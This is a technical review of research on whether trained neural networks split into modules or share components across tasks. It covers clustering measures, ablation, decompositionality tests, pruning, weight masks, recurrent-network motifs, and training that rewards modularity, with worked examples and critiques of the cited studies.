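Testing on new data is another sensible safeguard for any summary. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on different names, the match was poor, so the translation had not captured a procedure that works for names in general. But the check did not expose the problem in their main experiments, where the translations did generalise to unseen test sentences.

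Even restricting translations to linear ones is not enough to determine whether tasks share a unit. The change from $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ to $u$, $v$ and $w$ is linear, and it made the shared unit disappear. For their linear translations, Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations and reflections, which preserve angles. In the example, $y_1$ reads the hidden layer along the direction (1, 1, 0) and $y_2$ along (0, 1, 1). These directions are 60 degrees apart, so no rotation or reflection can turn them into two separate coordinates, and the tasks still overlap. The outputs $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$ also share units, but they read along perpendicular directions, so a rotation can remove the overlap.

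Modules of neurons and lists of attention heads allow much less freedom than this because each part is a fixed set of units, so the theorem does not make them trivial. They have the same weakness as in the first example, where fixed, non-overlapping groups have no good place for $h_2$. Geiger and colleagues regard the restriction to non-overlapping groups as a shortcoming of earlier theory, because features in neural networks typically spread over overlapping sets of neurons. They solve this by changing coordinates before forming the groups, but then one must again decide which coordinate changes to allow.

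### The size of the errors

These results establish that the losses are possible, and in some cases unavoidable, but they do not establish that the losses are large in real networks. For an average, the covariance formula at least identifies what to measure. Dividing the error by the averaged term gives

$$\frac{\text{error}}{n\,\bar{w}\,\bar{h}} = \rho \cdot \frac{\sigma_w}{\bar{w}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_h}{\bar{h}}$$

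where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_h$ are the standard deviations of the weights and activities across the module, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Suppose the weights vary by twice their mean and the activities by once their mean. A correlation of 0.05 then produces an error of 10%, and a correlation of 0.5 produces an error as large as the averaged term itself. Nothing in the algebra determines which is typical, and $\rho$ can change from one input to the next.

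The formula also covers only a single sum, while a real network applies nonlinear functions after many of its sums. Suppose $h_3 = 0$ and the next unit outputs $y_2 - 0.75$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If only $h_1$ is active, the summary overestimates $y_2$ by 0.5, but the next unit outputs 0 either way, so the error disappears. If only $h_2$ is active, the summary underestimates $y_2$ by 0.5 and gives the next unit an output of 0, when its output in the network is positive.

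## Dividing trained networks into clusters of units

The algebra shows what a division into modules can lose, but finding out whether trained networks contain groups worth separating requires examining the networks themselves. The most direct method is to treat the weights as connections in a graph and look for groups of neurons that connect strongly to one another and weakly to the rest. Graph clustering, which researchers also use to find communities in social networks, can identify these groups without running the network on any data.

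The version described here comes from *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) replaced that paper and has a larger set of experiments.

### From weights to clusters

The procedure first turns the network into a graph. Every neuron becomes a node, including the input pixels and the output scores. An edge connects two neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength $A_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the weight between them. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, the nodes are whole channels. The strength of an edge is then the sum of the absolute weights in the filter that links two channels.

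A measure called the normalised cut, or n-cut, then scores any division of the nodes into clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster $X_i$. The volume $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the degrees of its nodes, where a node's degree $d$ is the total strength of its edges. A low n-cut means most connections stay inside clusters. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses a cluster border.

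In the earlier network with three hidden units and two outputs, all four edges have strength 1. The cluster $\{h_1, y_1, h_2\}$ has volume 5, the cluster $\{y_2, h_3\}$ has volume 3, and one edge runs between them. The n-cut is therefore 1/5 + 1/3 ≈ 0.53, so on average about 27% of a cluster's connection strength crosses the border.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for large graphs, so the researchers use an approximation called spectral clustering. It gives each node $i$ a number $u_i$ in a way that keeps this ratio small:

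$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(u_i-u_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i u_i^2}$$

The ratio is small only if strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. The best solutions are the eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D-A)$ with the smallest eigenvalues, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Taking $k$ of these eigenvectors gives each node $k$ coordinates, and the standard k-means algorithm then groups nearby nodes into $k$ clusters.

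Any uneven set of weights will cluster to some extent, so the researchers compare the trained network's n-cut with that of shuffled networks. They randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the resulting network in the same way, and repeat this many times. Each shuffled network has the same weights in each layer as the trained one, including the same number of zeros, but in different places.

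### How clustered the networks are

The 2020 experiments used networks with four fully connected hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The researchers trained them to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). They trained half of the networks with dropout, which randomly sets neurons' activity to zero during training. They then pruned the networks, setting weights to zero until 10% remained, because pressure to use few connections plausibly produces modularity in biology. They divided each pruned network into four clusters and compared it with 320 shuffled copies.

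| Dataset | Dropout | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Most of the trained networks were more clustered than all of their shuffled versions. The exception was training on CIFAR-10 without dropout, where five of the ten networks were less clustered than all of their shuffled versions.

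The differences are statistically clear but often small. In the MNIST networks trained without dropout, about 50% of the connection strength crosses cluster borders, compared with 51% after shuffling. The largest difference is for Fashion-MNIST with dropout, where the share is 43% before shuffling and 50% after. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

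Pruning lowers the n-cut partly by making a network sparse. This effect appeared in networks trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn. Without dropout, pruning reduced the mean n-cut of these networks from 2.34 to 2.09, but their shuffled copies averaged 2.08, so the weights were no more clustered than chance. When the random dataset was cut to 3,000 images, the networks without dropout memorised the labels, and after pruning all ten were more clustered than all of their shuffles. This suggests that the extra clustering comes with learning, and that gradient descent and pruning alone do not produce it.

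Dropout consistently increased clustering. This surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reduce clustering because a neuron that cannot rely on any particular input should spread its weights widely.

Filan and colleagues repeated the tests with 12 clusters and usually 50 shuffles, and got less consistent results. In small convolutional networks, pruning did not increase clustering relative to the shuffles. Larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 were typically no more clustered than their shuffles unless training included both dropout and pruning. But six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were all significantly more clustered than their shuffles. All of these networks classify images, so the results may not carry over to language models.

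The number of clusters also matters. With two clusters, none of the pruned MNIST or Fashion-MNIST networks was significantly clustered, although results for 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters were similar to one another. A very low n-cut can be misleading. Some networks trained with a penalty on large weights had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks.

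If a trained network is more clustered than networks made by randomly shuffling its weights, then training has arranged the weights into clusters more than chance would. This does not show that the clusters are separate mechanisms, because around half of the connection strength still runs between clusters, which is enough for them to depend heavily on one another.

Shuffling a whole weight matrix evens out differences in connection strength between neurons, so a trained network could also score better than its shuffled versions partly because some of its neurons have much stronger connections than others. A stricter comparison would rearrange the weights while keeping each neuron's total connection strength the same.

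### Whether the clusters have distinct functions

Ablation tests more directly whether clusters matter to what the network does. The 2020 researchers divided a Fashion-MNIST network into ten clusters and removed the part of each cluster that lay in a given layer. They counted a part as important if it made up at least 5% of its layer, removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and the drop was larger than for any of 100 random groups of the same size. Some parts met all three criteria, but many were too small or had little effect on accuracy.

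They also removed important parts in pairs. When removing an early part did no further damage once a later part was gone, they inferred that the early part sends all its information to the later one. This produced a rough map of which parts depend on which, not just a list of separate clusters. But they cautioned that they had learned almost nothing about what any cluster specifically does.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger set of tests in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They clustered neurons using either the weights or the correlations between neurons' activities, split the clusters by layer, and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group was "important" if removing it reduced accuracy, and "coherent" if its neurons responded to related features.

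The main statistic is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th group's fractional rank among its random counterparts and is low for the most important groups. Its expected value is 0.98 if the clusters are no better than random. For importance, it was higher than 0.98 in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, ranging from 1.10 to 2.54.

A few very important groups can produce this result, because the logarithm gives most weight to ranks near zero. The average group was more important than its random counterparts in only 7 of the 20 combinations. Clustering therefore finds more exceptionally important groups than chance would, but a typical cluster is often no more important than a random set of neurons. The random groups matched the clusters only in size and layer, so some clusters may have scored as important because their neurons had large weights.

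The clusters' coherence depended on how Hod and colleagues measured it. In one test, they generated an image for each group of neurons that excited all of them as strongly as possible. Clusters usually responded more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster detect related features.

Hod and colleagues also tested whether clusters served particular classes. They measured how much accuracy dropped for each class after removing a cluster, then took the difference between the largest and smallest drops. On average, this difference was smaller for clusters than for random groups in all 20 combinations. In VGG-16, an ImageNet network, removing a cluster did more damage overall than removing random neurons, but the damage was more even across classes.

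If we treat recognising each class as a separate task, I interpret the numbers to mean that these clusters are more like components that several tasks share than modules for individual tasks. The test does not show whether the classes use a cluster in the same way.

Later summaries differ in emphasis. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, call image networks "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, more cautiously notes that only some of the groups are important and coherent, which fits the results better.

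### Clustering by inputs or by outputs

Researchers can group neurons by similar behavior instead of by their weights, but the groups depend on which kind of similarity they use, such as what activates the neurons or what the neurons affect. For example, two neurons might both respond to vertical strokes, while one raises the score for the digit 1 and the other raises the score for 4. These neurons would be grouped together based on what activates them, but not based on what they affect.

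Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two approaches in 249 networks trained on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Their two "upstream" measures compare how neurons' activities vary together across inputs, or how sensitive the neurons are to each pixel. Their two "downstream" measures compare the neurons' effects on the outputs, or quantify how much one neuron's effect on the loss depends on another's activity. Each measure also has a version that adjusts for scale, making eight in all.

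Within each layer, they looked for the clusters that maximise Newman's modularity score $Q$. Let $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ be the similarity of units $i$ and $j$, leaving out each unit's similarity to itself and scaling the rest to sum to 1. Let $a_i$ be the sum of row $i$, and let $P_{ic}$ be 1 if unit $i$ is in cluster $c$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$Q=\sum_c\sum_{i,j}P_{ic}P_{jc}\left(\tilde{A}_{ij}-a_i a_j\right)$$

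The $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ term adds up the similarity inside clusters, and is highest when every unit is in the same cluster. The $a_i a_j$ term subtracts the similarity we would expect by chance, given each unit's total. Putting everything in one cluster therefore scores 0. Maximising $Q$ also determines the number of clusters, which researchers must choose in advance when using the n-cut.

Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to give similar results. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. This disagreement was slightly stronger in untrained networks, so training did not create it.

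Whether two tasks use different functional modules therefore depends on which kind of similarity defines the modules. Downstream similarity seems more relevant to sharing, because a task depends on a unit through the unit's effect on the output. However, clustering by downstream similarity would separate two neurons that detect the same feature for different tasks, so the clusters would not show that the tasks rely on the same information.

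Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised $Q$ more than the other training methods they tried, but hardly changed the number of clusters. They conclude that dropout makes neurons within a cluster behave like near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can replace another when training switches it off. They note that this redundancy has little to do with what people usually mean by a module. It may also explain why dropout made the weights more clustered in the experiments by Filan and colleagues.

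### Signs and shared units

Spectral clustering needs non-negative edge strengths. If positive and negative weights could cancel, a neuron with strong connections might have a degree of zero, which is a problem because the n-cut divides by sums of degrees. Taking the absolute values of the weights avoids this but discards whether a connection raises or lowers another neuron's activity.

For the earlier example $y = h_1 - h_2$, the graph has two edges of strength 1, the same as for $y = h_1 + h_2$. The correlation graphs that Hod and colleagues use have the same limitation, because squaring a correlation removes its sign. A weight graph also leaves out how active each neuron is, although the covariance formula shows that a group's contribution depends on weights and activities together.

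Hard clustering, which puts each unit in exactly one cluster, creates a separate problem for shared units. In the small example, moving $h_2$ from the first cluster to the second leaves the n-cut at 0.53, so the n-cut doesn't favour either placement. Putting $h_2$ in a cluster by itself would make the shared unit visible, but it raises the n-cut to 1.67 because all of $h_2$'s connections then cross a border. Even after dividing by the number of clusters, this score is about twice as bad.

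$Q$ behaves similarly if we use the same connections as the similarities. It is 0.22 with $h_2$ in either of the two clusters and 0.16 with $h_2$ alone. But the formula also allows fractional memberships that add up to 1 for each unit, and placing $h_2$ half in each cluster gives 0.25, more than any of the hard divisions. Lange and colleagues report cases where fractional membership maximised $Q$, though they used only hard clusters in their experiments.

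Fractional membership shows that $h_2$ is unusual but still describes it poorly, because each task needs all of $h_2$, not half. Overlapping-community methods can avoid this by allowing a unit to be a full member of several groups.

Stochastic block models instead give each pair of groups its own typical connection strength, so the expected strength of the edge between units $i$ and $j$ is $B_{g_i g_j}$, where $g_i$ is the group of unit $i$. Groups do not need strong internal connections, so $h_2$ could form its own group with strong links to both outputs. The basic model still puts each unit in one group, but mixed-membership versions let a unit belong to several.

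These methods would be better suited to finding shared units, but their extra flexibility also makes it easier for them to fit noise. A unit with strong connections to two groups may not be shared, so researchers would still need to ablate it and check that performance on both tasks drops.

### Decompositionality

A more recent approach defines modules by what they compute and allows them to overlap, up to a limit. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask whether a classifier can be split into smaller parts, one for each class, that together make the same predictions. Let $S_k$ be the set of units in part $k$ and $S$ the set of all units in the network. A classifier is decomposable in their sense if it meets three conditions:

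$$\Pr[\text{predictions differ}\mid\text{input near the boundary}]\le\varepsilon$$

$$\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}\le\gamma\ \text{ for all } i\ne j,\qquad \frac{|S_k|}{|S|}\le 1-\eta$$

The boundary is where a tiny change in the input can alter the predicted class. Lee and colleagues focus on it because two classifiers can have the same overall accuracy but disagree on many borderline inputs. The other two conditions exclude trivial solutions, such as using a complete copy of the network for every class.

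In the experiments, they allowed disagreement on at most 10% of borderline inputs, an overlap of at most 0.5, and parts containing at most 70% of the original units. The borderline inputs were the 20% with the smallest gap between the network's highest and second-highest scores.

SAVED starts with a copy of the whole network for each class. It generates inputs very close to the decision boundary by altering an input until the prediction changes, then repeatedly halving the distance between the original and altered versions. It uses these and ordinary inputs to learn which neurons or channels each copy should keep, without changing the remaining weights. The combined classifier chooses the class whose pruned copy gives the highest score.

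Lee and colleagues tested this on BERT-small, a language model, with two text-classification tasks, DBPedia-14 (14 classes) and AG News (four classes). They also tried existing pruning methods, including Wanda, which removes weights based on their size and the activity of their inputs.

| Task | Method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Meets all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
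| DBPedia-14 | SAVED | 5.2% | 0.36 | yes |
| AG News | SAVED | 21.3% | 0.40 | no |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | no |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing whole units | 38.0% | 0.99 | no |

The two vision models tested on CIFAR-10, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed in every configuration. Removing whole units kept the overlap between the parts below 0.5 but changed more than 10% of the borderline predictions. Removing single weights could preserve the predictions only if the parts overlapped almost completely.

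Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers are decomposable and vision models are not, and suggest that image classes share many features. The evidence for this general contrast is thin, because the language result comes from a single model that passed on one task and failed on the other.

Even the successful case is less modular than it sounds. Each part kept half of the units, and two random halves of a network have an expected overlap of 1/3. The largest overlap on DBPedia-14 was 0.36, only slightly higher, so about 53% of the units in each of those two parts also belonged to the other. Not every part described its class well, either. The worst one disagreed with the original network on 51% of borderline inputs, and the combined classifier passed because the other parts could compensate.

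The overlap limit is the main difficulty in using this test to study sharing. Suppose all 14 classes use the same 40% of a network's units, and each class also has its own 4%. Any two parts overlap by 40/48 ≈ 0.83, so the network fails by definition, even though we could describe its structure exactly as one shared core and 14 small additions. The vision models that fail might have a simple structure like this or a more tangled one, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

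The limit can also miss sharing on a smaller scale. If every class used the same 5% of the units and another 5% of its own, the overlap would be 1/3 and the network could pass, even though removing the shared units might disrupt all 14 classes.

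## Networks whose shared parts are known in advance

A network that fails the decompositionality test might have a shared core or no clear structure at all, and it is hard to tell which when the network's actual structure is unknown. Researchers can get a better idea of that structure by training a network on a task whose sub-functions they understand. They then summarise the network and check whether the summary recovers the sub-functions and their overlap. For example, if two outputs depend on the same intermediate value, the summary should show one part that feeds both.

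In most of these experiments, however, researchers know the structure of the task but not of the network. A network could compute the intermediate value once, compute it separately in two places, or not compute it at all. Méloux and colleagues found XOR networks that matched two different algorithms, so even a simple task does not determine how a network computes its answer. When a summary does not match the structure of the task, either the summary is wrong or the network solves the task in another way. Toy models small enough to work out by hand avoid this problem, and researchers use them to test methods that split weights into parts.

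### Three networks merged into one

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, ran an early test of this kind. They generated data from three small networks with random weights, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs. They joined the three datasets and trained a single network with 45 units in each layer on the result. The three parts of the data are unrelated, so an ideal summary would show three separate networks.

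During training, a penalty on the size of the weights pushed unneeded ones towards zero, and the researchers later ignored connections below a threshold. Within each layer, they grouped units with similar connections to the layers before and after. This is closer to a stochastic block model than to the n-cut. The probability that unit $k$ belongs to group $c$ is

$$q_{k,c}\;\propto\;\pi_c\prod_i \tau_{c,i}^{\,A_{ik}}\prod_j (\tau'_{c,j})^{B_{kj}}$$

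$A_{ik}$ is 1 if unit $i$ in the previous layer connects to unit $k$, and $B_{kj}$ is 1 if unit $k$ connects to unit $j$ in the next layer. Both are 0 otherwise. $\pi_c$ is the share of units in group $c$, $\tau_{c,i}$ is the probability that a connection into the group comes from unit $i$, and $\tau'_{c,j}$ is the probability that a connection out of it goes to unit $j$. An algorithm alternates between estimating the group memberships and these probabilities.

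The method recovered the three networks. Watanabe and colleagues then generated new data from three networks that were no longer independent. They added between one and ten of the twelve possible links, each from a whole group of units in one network to a group in the next layer of another. With up to seven links, the method still grouped the units almost correctly. With eight or more it began to fail, because groups in the same layer now often had many of the same connections, and the method tells groups apart by differences in their connections.

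The method tolerates a lot of overlap here, but the evidence is one diagram for each number of links, with no error rate. The added links also join whole groups, and a single shared unit would be easier to miss. One version of the final summary links two groups only if the fraction of possible connections between them exceeds a threshold. If one unit in a group of 15 connects to every unit in another group of 15, that makes 15 of 225 possible connections, or 7%, so this version could easily omit the link. Another version links two groups if there is any connection between them, which would keep this link but also any accidental ones.

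In a separate experiment, Watanabe and colleagues trained 300 networks on smaller data of the same type. Networks with clearer divisions between modules tended to make smaller errors on new data (correlation −0.58). They then mixed inputs from the first part of the data into the other two parts. The correlation weakened to −0.33 when the mixture was 60% shared input, and was close to zero at 80%. Clear modular structure was therefore a sign of smaller errors only when the parts of the data were largely independent.

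### Pruning a network to reveal its structure

In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) tested tasks with shared parts built in. They mostly used Boolean functions, which turn yes/no inputs into yes/no outputs, and drew each one as a diagram of logic gates. In one function, three gates feed two later gates, each of which feeds eight outputs.

A network with hidden layers of only three and two units can learn this function. To see whether wider networks also relied on a few shared units, the researchers multiplied the absolute weights along each path to the outputs, then counted how many hidden units were needed to cover 90% of the total over all paths. Ordinary trained networks needed nearly all of their hidden units, whatever their width. These networks may still compute the shared values, but if so, they spread them over many units. A summary could therefore correctly show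 that a network has no small shared part, even though the task can be solved with one.

Patil and colleagues therefore pruned the networks. They gave each hidden unit the score $|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\,a|$, which estimates how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if the unit's activity $a$ were zero. They removed the lowest-scoring units, retrained the network, and repeated this until accuracy fell. Then they went back a step and removed fewer units at a time. They next did the same for individual weights, removing the smallest ones first.

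Pruning weights alone usually reduced the second hidden layer to the two shared units but did not reduce the first layer to three. The researchers suggest that early rounds of weight pruning remove some connections from every unit, so no unit keeps the dense connections that the first shared part needs. Pruning units before weights solved this problem.

To find modules in the pruned network, they listed the later units each unit could reach and clustered units with similar lists. They merged two clusters in neighbouring layers if at least 90% of the connections leaving the first went to the second and at least 90% of those entering the second came from the first.

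The method's test for separating two units can fail to separate a shared unit from its neighbours, even though the shared unit reaches more outputs. The test separates two units only if they have fewer later units in common than chance would give. In the earlier example with three hidden units, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ have the lists (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). $h_1$ and $h_2$ have one later unit in common, and chance also gives $1 \times 2 / 2 = 1$, so the test would not separate them. Sharing is easier to detect when more units depend on the shared part, and Patil and colleagues found that their success rate rose with the number of outputs that used it.

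The experiments used 36 networks for each of four test functions, with different widths, depths and starting weights. The method usually recovered the structure when the network was deeper than the function's diagram. It also found two separate modules in 33 of 36 networks that classified two handwritten digits side by side, although this is an easy case because the two halves of the task share nothing.

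The most relevant experiments gradually increased the overlap between two sub-functions with four inputs each. When the sub-functions shared three inputs, the method usually separated the shared inputs from the private ones, but it tended to put the early hidden units into a single module. When they shared all four, some networks came out as a single module throughout, and others divided only in the later layers. In some networks with two hidden layers, one cluster in the first layer served a single output module while another served both.

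If the network has a shared component, a summary should show this last result. Pruning continued until removing more weights would have reduced accuracy, so both outputs probably do depend on the shared cluster. Yet Patil and colleagues could not match the structure to any valid diagram of the function, and their scoring typically counts such networks as failures. The networks may share work in a way the researchers had not anticipated. Pruning may also have caused some of the sharing, since a network with few hidden units is more likely to reuse them.

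### The same function learned twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked in the opposite direction, choosing a sub-function and then searching for the weights that perform it. After training a network on the full task, they froze its weights and trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight. A penalty on keeping weights encouraged the mask to keep only those the sub-function needs.

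They studied weights because tasks can share a unit without sharing the weights around it. A unit can carry different information at different times, so the masks can show separation between tasks that a list of units would not show.

Their first network either added or multiplied two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input to choose the operation. Both operations used the same input and output units. The masks overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation. However, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if it had used all of addition's weights, the two masks would have shared only 26% (1/3.8) of their combined weights.

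The next task was to add two pairs of numbers, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. Ideally, a network would use a single adder for both pairs. Csordás and colleagues tested a feedforward network and an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several time steps. They gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, so it could in principle use the same weights for both.

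| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

Both networks had learned addition twice. Removing the weights for one sum nearly destroyed the network's ability to compute it but barely affected the other sum. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether tasks share weights depends more on whether they have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they require the same computation.

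They found something similar when they trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different way. Only the first layer has to change between tasks, and they retrained it every time. The network still used mostly new weights for each task until it ran out of free ones. When the researchers started each mask with a strong preference for weights already in use, the later layers shared much more of their weights between tasks, so sharing was possible even though ordinary training did not lead to it. Their explanation is that a standard network has no easy way to send data from different places to the same module without also changing how it represents the data.

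In image classifiers, Hod and colleagues found that removing a cluster of neurons hurt performance fairly evenly across classes. Csordás and colleagues used their masks to find and remove the weights that only one class needed in CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy on that class fell sharply, while accuracy on the others changed little. Both findings can hold if classes share many neurons but also have some weights of their own. A neuron-level summary would then overstate how much the classes share.

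However, the measured overlap between masks depends partly on how researchers train them. Separately trained masks for different classes tend to keep different weights. In *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021) trained the masks to keep the same weights where possible, so that combining one module per class would produce a small network. They also cite work showing that masks can make networks with random weights perform a task, so a mask may create a function as well as find one. The double-addition result is less vulnerable to these objections because it is based on what the network can still do without the weights in a mask.

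### Many tasks in one recurrent network

A recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself at every time step, can learn many tasks with known similarities. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes a set of tasks in which the network sees an angle. In MemoryPro, it has to remember the angle after the input disappears and then report it. In MemoryAnti, it has to report the opposite direction instead. Both tasks require storing an angle, so a network could use the same memory mechanism for both.

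In 2019, Yang and colleagues described a network trained on many such tasks by clustering its units according to the tasks they took part in. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked instead at how the state of the whole network changes over time. A dynamical motif is a pattern in these changes that performs some computation. Researchers can look for motifs by holding the input $u$ constant and finding fixed points, which are states $x^*$ that the network does not leave:

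$$x^* = F(x^*, u)$$

where $F$ is the network's update from one time step to the next. A ring of stable fixed points could store an angle, for example, with each point on the ring standing for a different angle.

Driscoll and colleagues found that networks reuse motifs between tasks and between periods of the same task. Clustering units by task can show that two tasks involve the same units, but it cannot establish that the tasks share a motif, because those units might store an angle in one task and compare two signals in the other. A single activity score for each task also combines all time steps, so it cannot show that two periods use the same mechanism. Motifs, however, describe the behaviour of the whole state and do not by themselves identify which units to ablate.

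*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a 2025 collection of simulated systems for testing models of neural activity, includes networks trained on 15 tasks, partly because these networks reuse motifs, which makes them easier to interpret. In 2026, *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* examined 20 networks, each trained on five decision tasks. While the network received the cue identifying the task, its activity occupied largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks. The fifth task required working memory because it presented its options in sequence, and its activity occupied a nearly perpendicular subspace.

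This fits what the tasks require, but overlapping activity is weaker evidence of sharing than ablation, because it does not show that the tasks depend on the same parts. In the 15-task networks, every task also uses the same input and output channels, the condition under which Csordás and colleagues found more sharing. Those networks therefore do not show whether similar computations would produce sharing without common inputs and outputs.

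### Training a network to be modular

Modules in an ordinary network are evidence about what training tends to produce. If researchers reward modularity during training, finding modules afterwards shows only that the reward worked. They would still need to test whether the modules do separate jobs or make the network easier to understand.

Researchers have tried several ways of imposing modularity. Filan and colleagues (2021) added a term to the loss that encourages clustering, and also tried starting from clustered weights. Both methods made small networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each neuron a position in space, penalised long connections more than short ones, and swapped neurons during training to shorten the connections further.

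Separating the weights does not necessarily separate the functions. Béna et al. (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two dense subnetworks that had to communicate to solve a task. The subnetworks took on different functions only when extremely few connections joined them. With even a moderate number, their functions became entangled. Three measures of specialisation gave broadly the same result.

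Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested a simple reward on a wider range of models. They divide the units on each side of a weight matrix $W$ into clusters and measure the share of squared weight that stays inside them:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}-\lambda C$$

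$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to clustering. They usually used four clusters and assigned units to them arbitrarily, since starting from clusters found in the network gave no lasting benefit. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, $C$ rose from 0.24 before fine-tuning, about the value expected by chance with four clusters, to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

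The loss in performance varied. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 perfectly with every weight matrix fully clustered. Golechha and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall overall in the models and tasks they studied, but they report that the modular version of Gemma, a language model with about a billion parameters, did worse on chemistry questions than the ordinary version.

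The modules were mostly no easier to interpret. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, some clusters were both necessary and sufficient for recognising a class, such as trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network also specialised by class. In Gemma, clusters hardly specialised in types of chemistry question with or without the reward. It is hard to draw any conclusion from the GPT-2 experiment because the paper interprets the same figure in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, fewer clusters in the modular model can answer correctly alone, but according to an appendix, more can.

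Golechha and colleagues extracted a circuit for each CIFAR-10 class by automated pruning, and the circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the modular one. The reward itself removes too few weights to explain this difference. A 64-by-64 layer with four equal clusters has 3,072 connections between clusters (the paper gives 1,024), about 1% of the network. Smaller circuits take less work to study, but the difference was measured only in small image classifiers, and a smaller circuit does not necessarily have a clearer function.

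Modular addition offers a better check, because earlier researchers had already found that a small transformer does it using waves of different frequencies. The modular transformer represented numbers with a similar set of frequencies, which suggests that it learned the same algorithm and that the reward only rearranged the weights.

Rewarding modularity can also remove the sharing that a summary is supposed to reveal. In the earlier example, suppose $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y_1$ form one cluster and $h_3$ and $y_2$ form the other. One of the four equal connections crosses between clusters, so $C = 0.75$. The network can raise $C$ to 1 by adding a unit $h_4$ to the second cluster that computes the same value as $h_2$:

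$$y_1 = h_1 + h_2, \qquad y_2 = h_4 + h_3$$

The outputs are unchanged, and the two modules now describe the layer exactly. But the network computes one value twice, much like the networks that learned addition twice. It could instead keep the sharing in an earlier layer, since the reward applies to each weight matrix separately.

The reward also does not specify what each cluster should do. Anthropic's GRAM method assigns each group of extra neurons to a field in the training data. This makes it better for obtaining modules with known functions, but the module boundaries come from the researchers' categories, so they are not evidence of how functions are divided within an ordinary network.

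### From small networks to large ones

Small networks are most useful for finding faults in a method. If a method cannot recover sharing in a network with a few dozen units and a known task, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Success on a small network is less informative. With a four-input Boolean function, for example, the network can train on all 16 possible cases, and the researchers know which sub-functions to look for.

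Small networks may also share less than large ones. The digit-recognition networks reused weights mainly when they had no free ones left, and a language model has to fit far more tasks into its weights.

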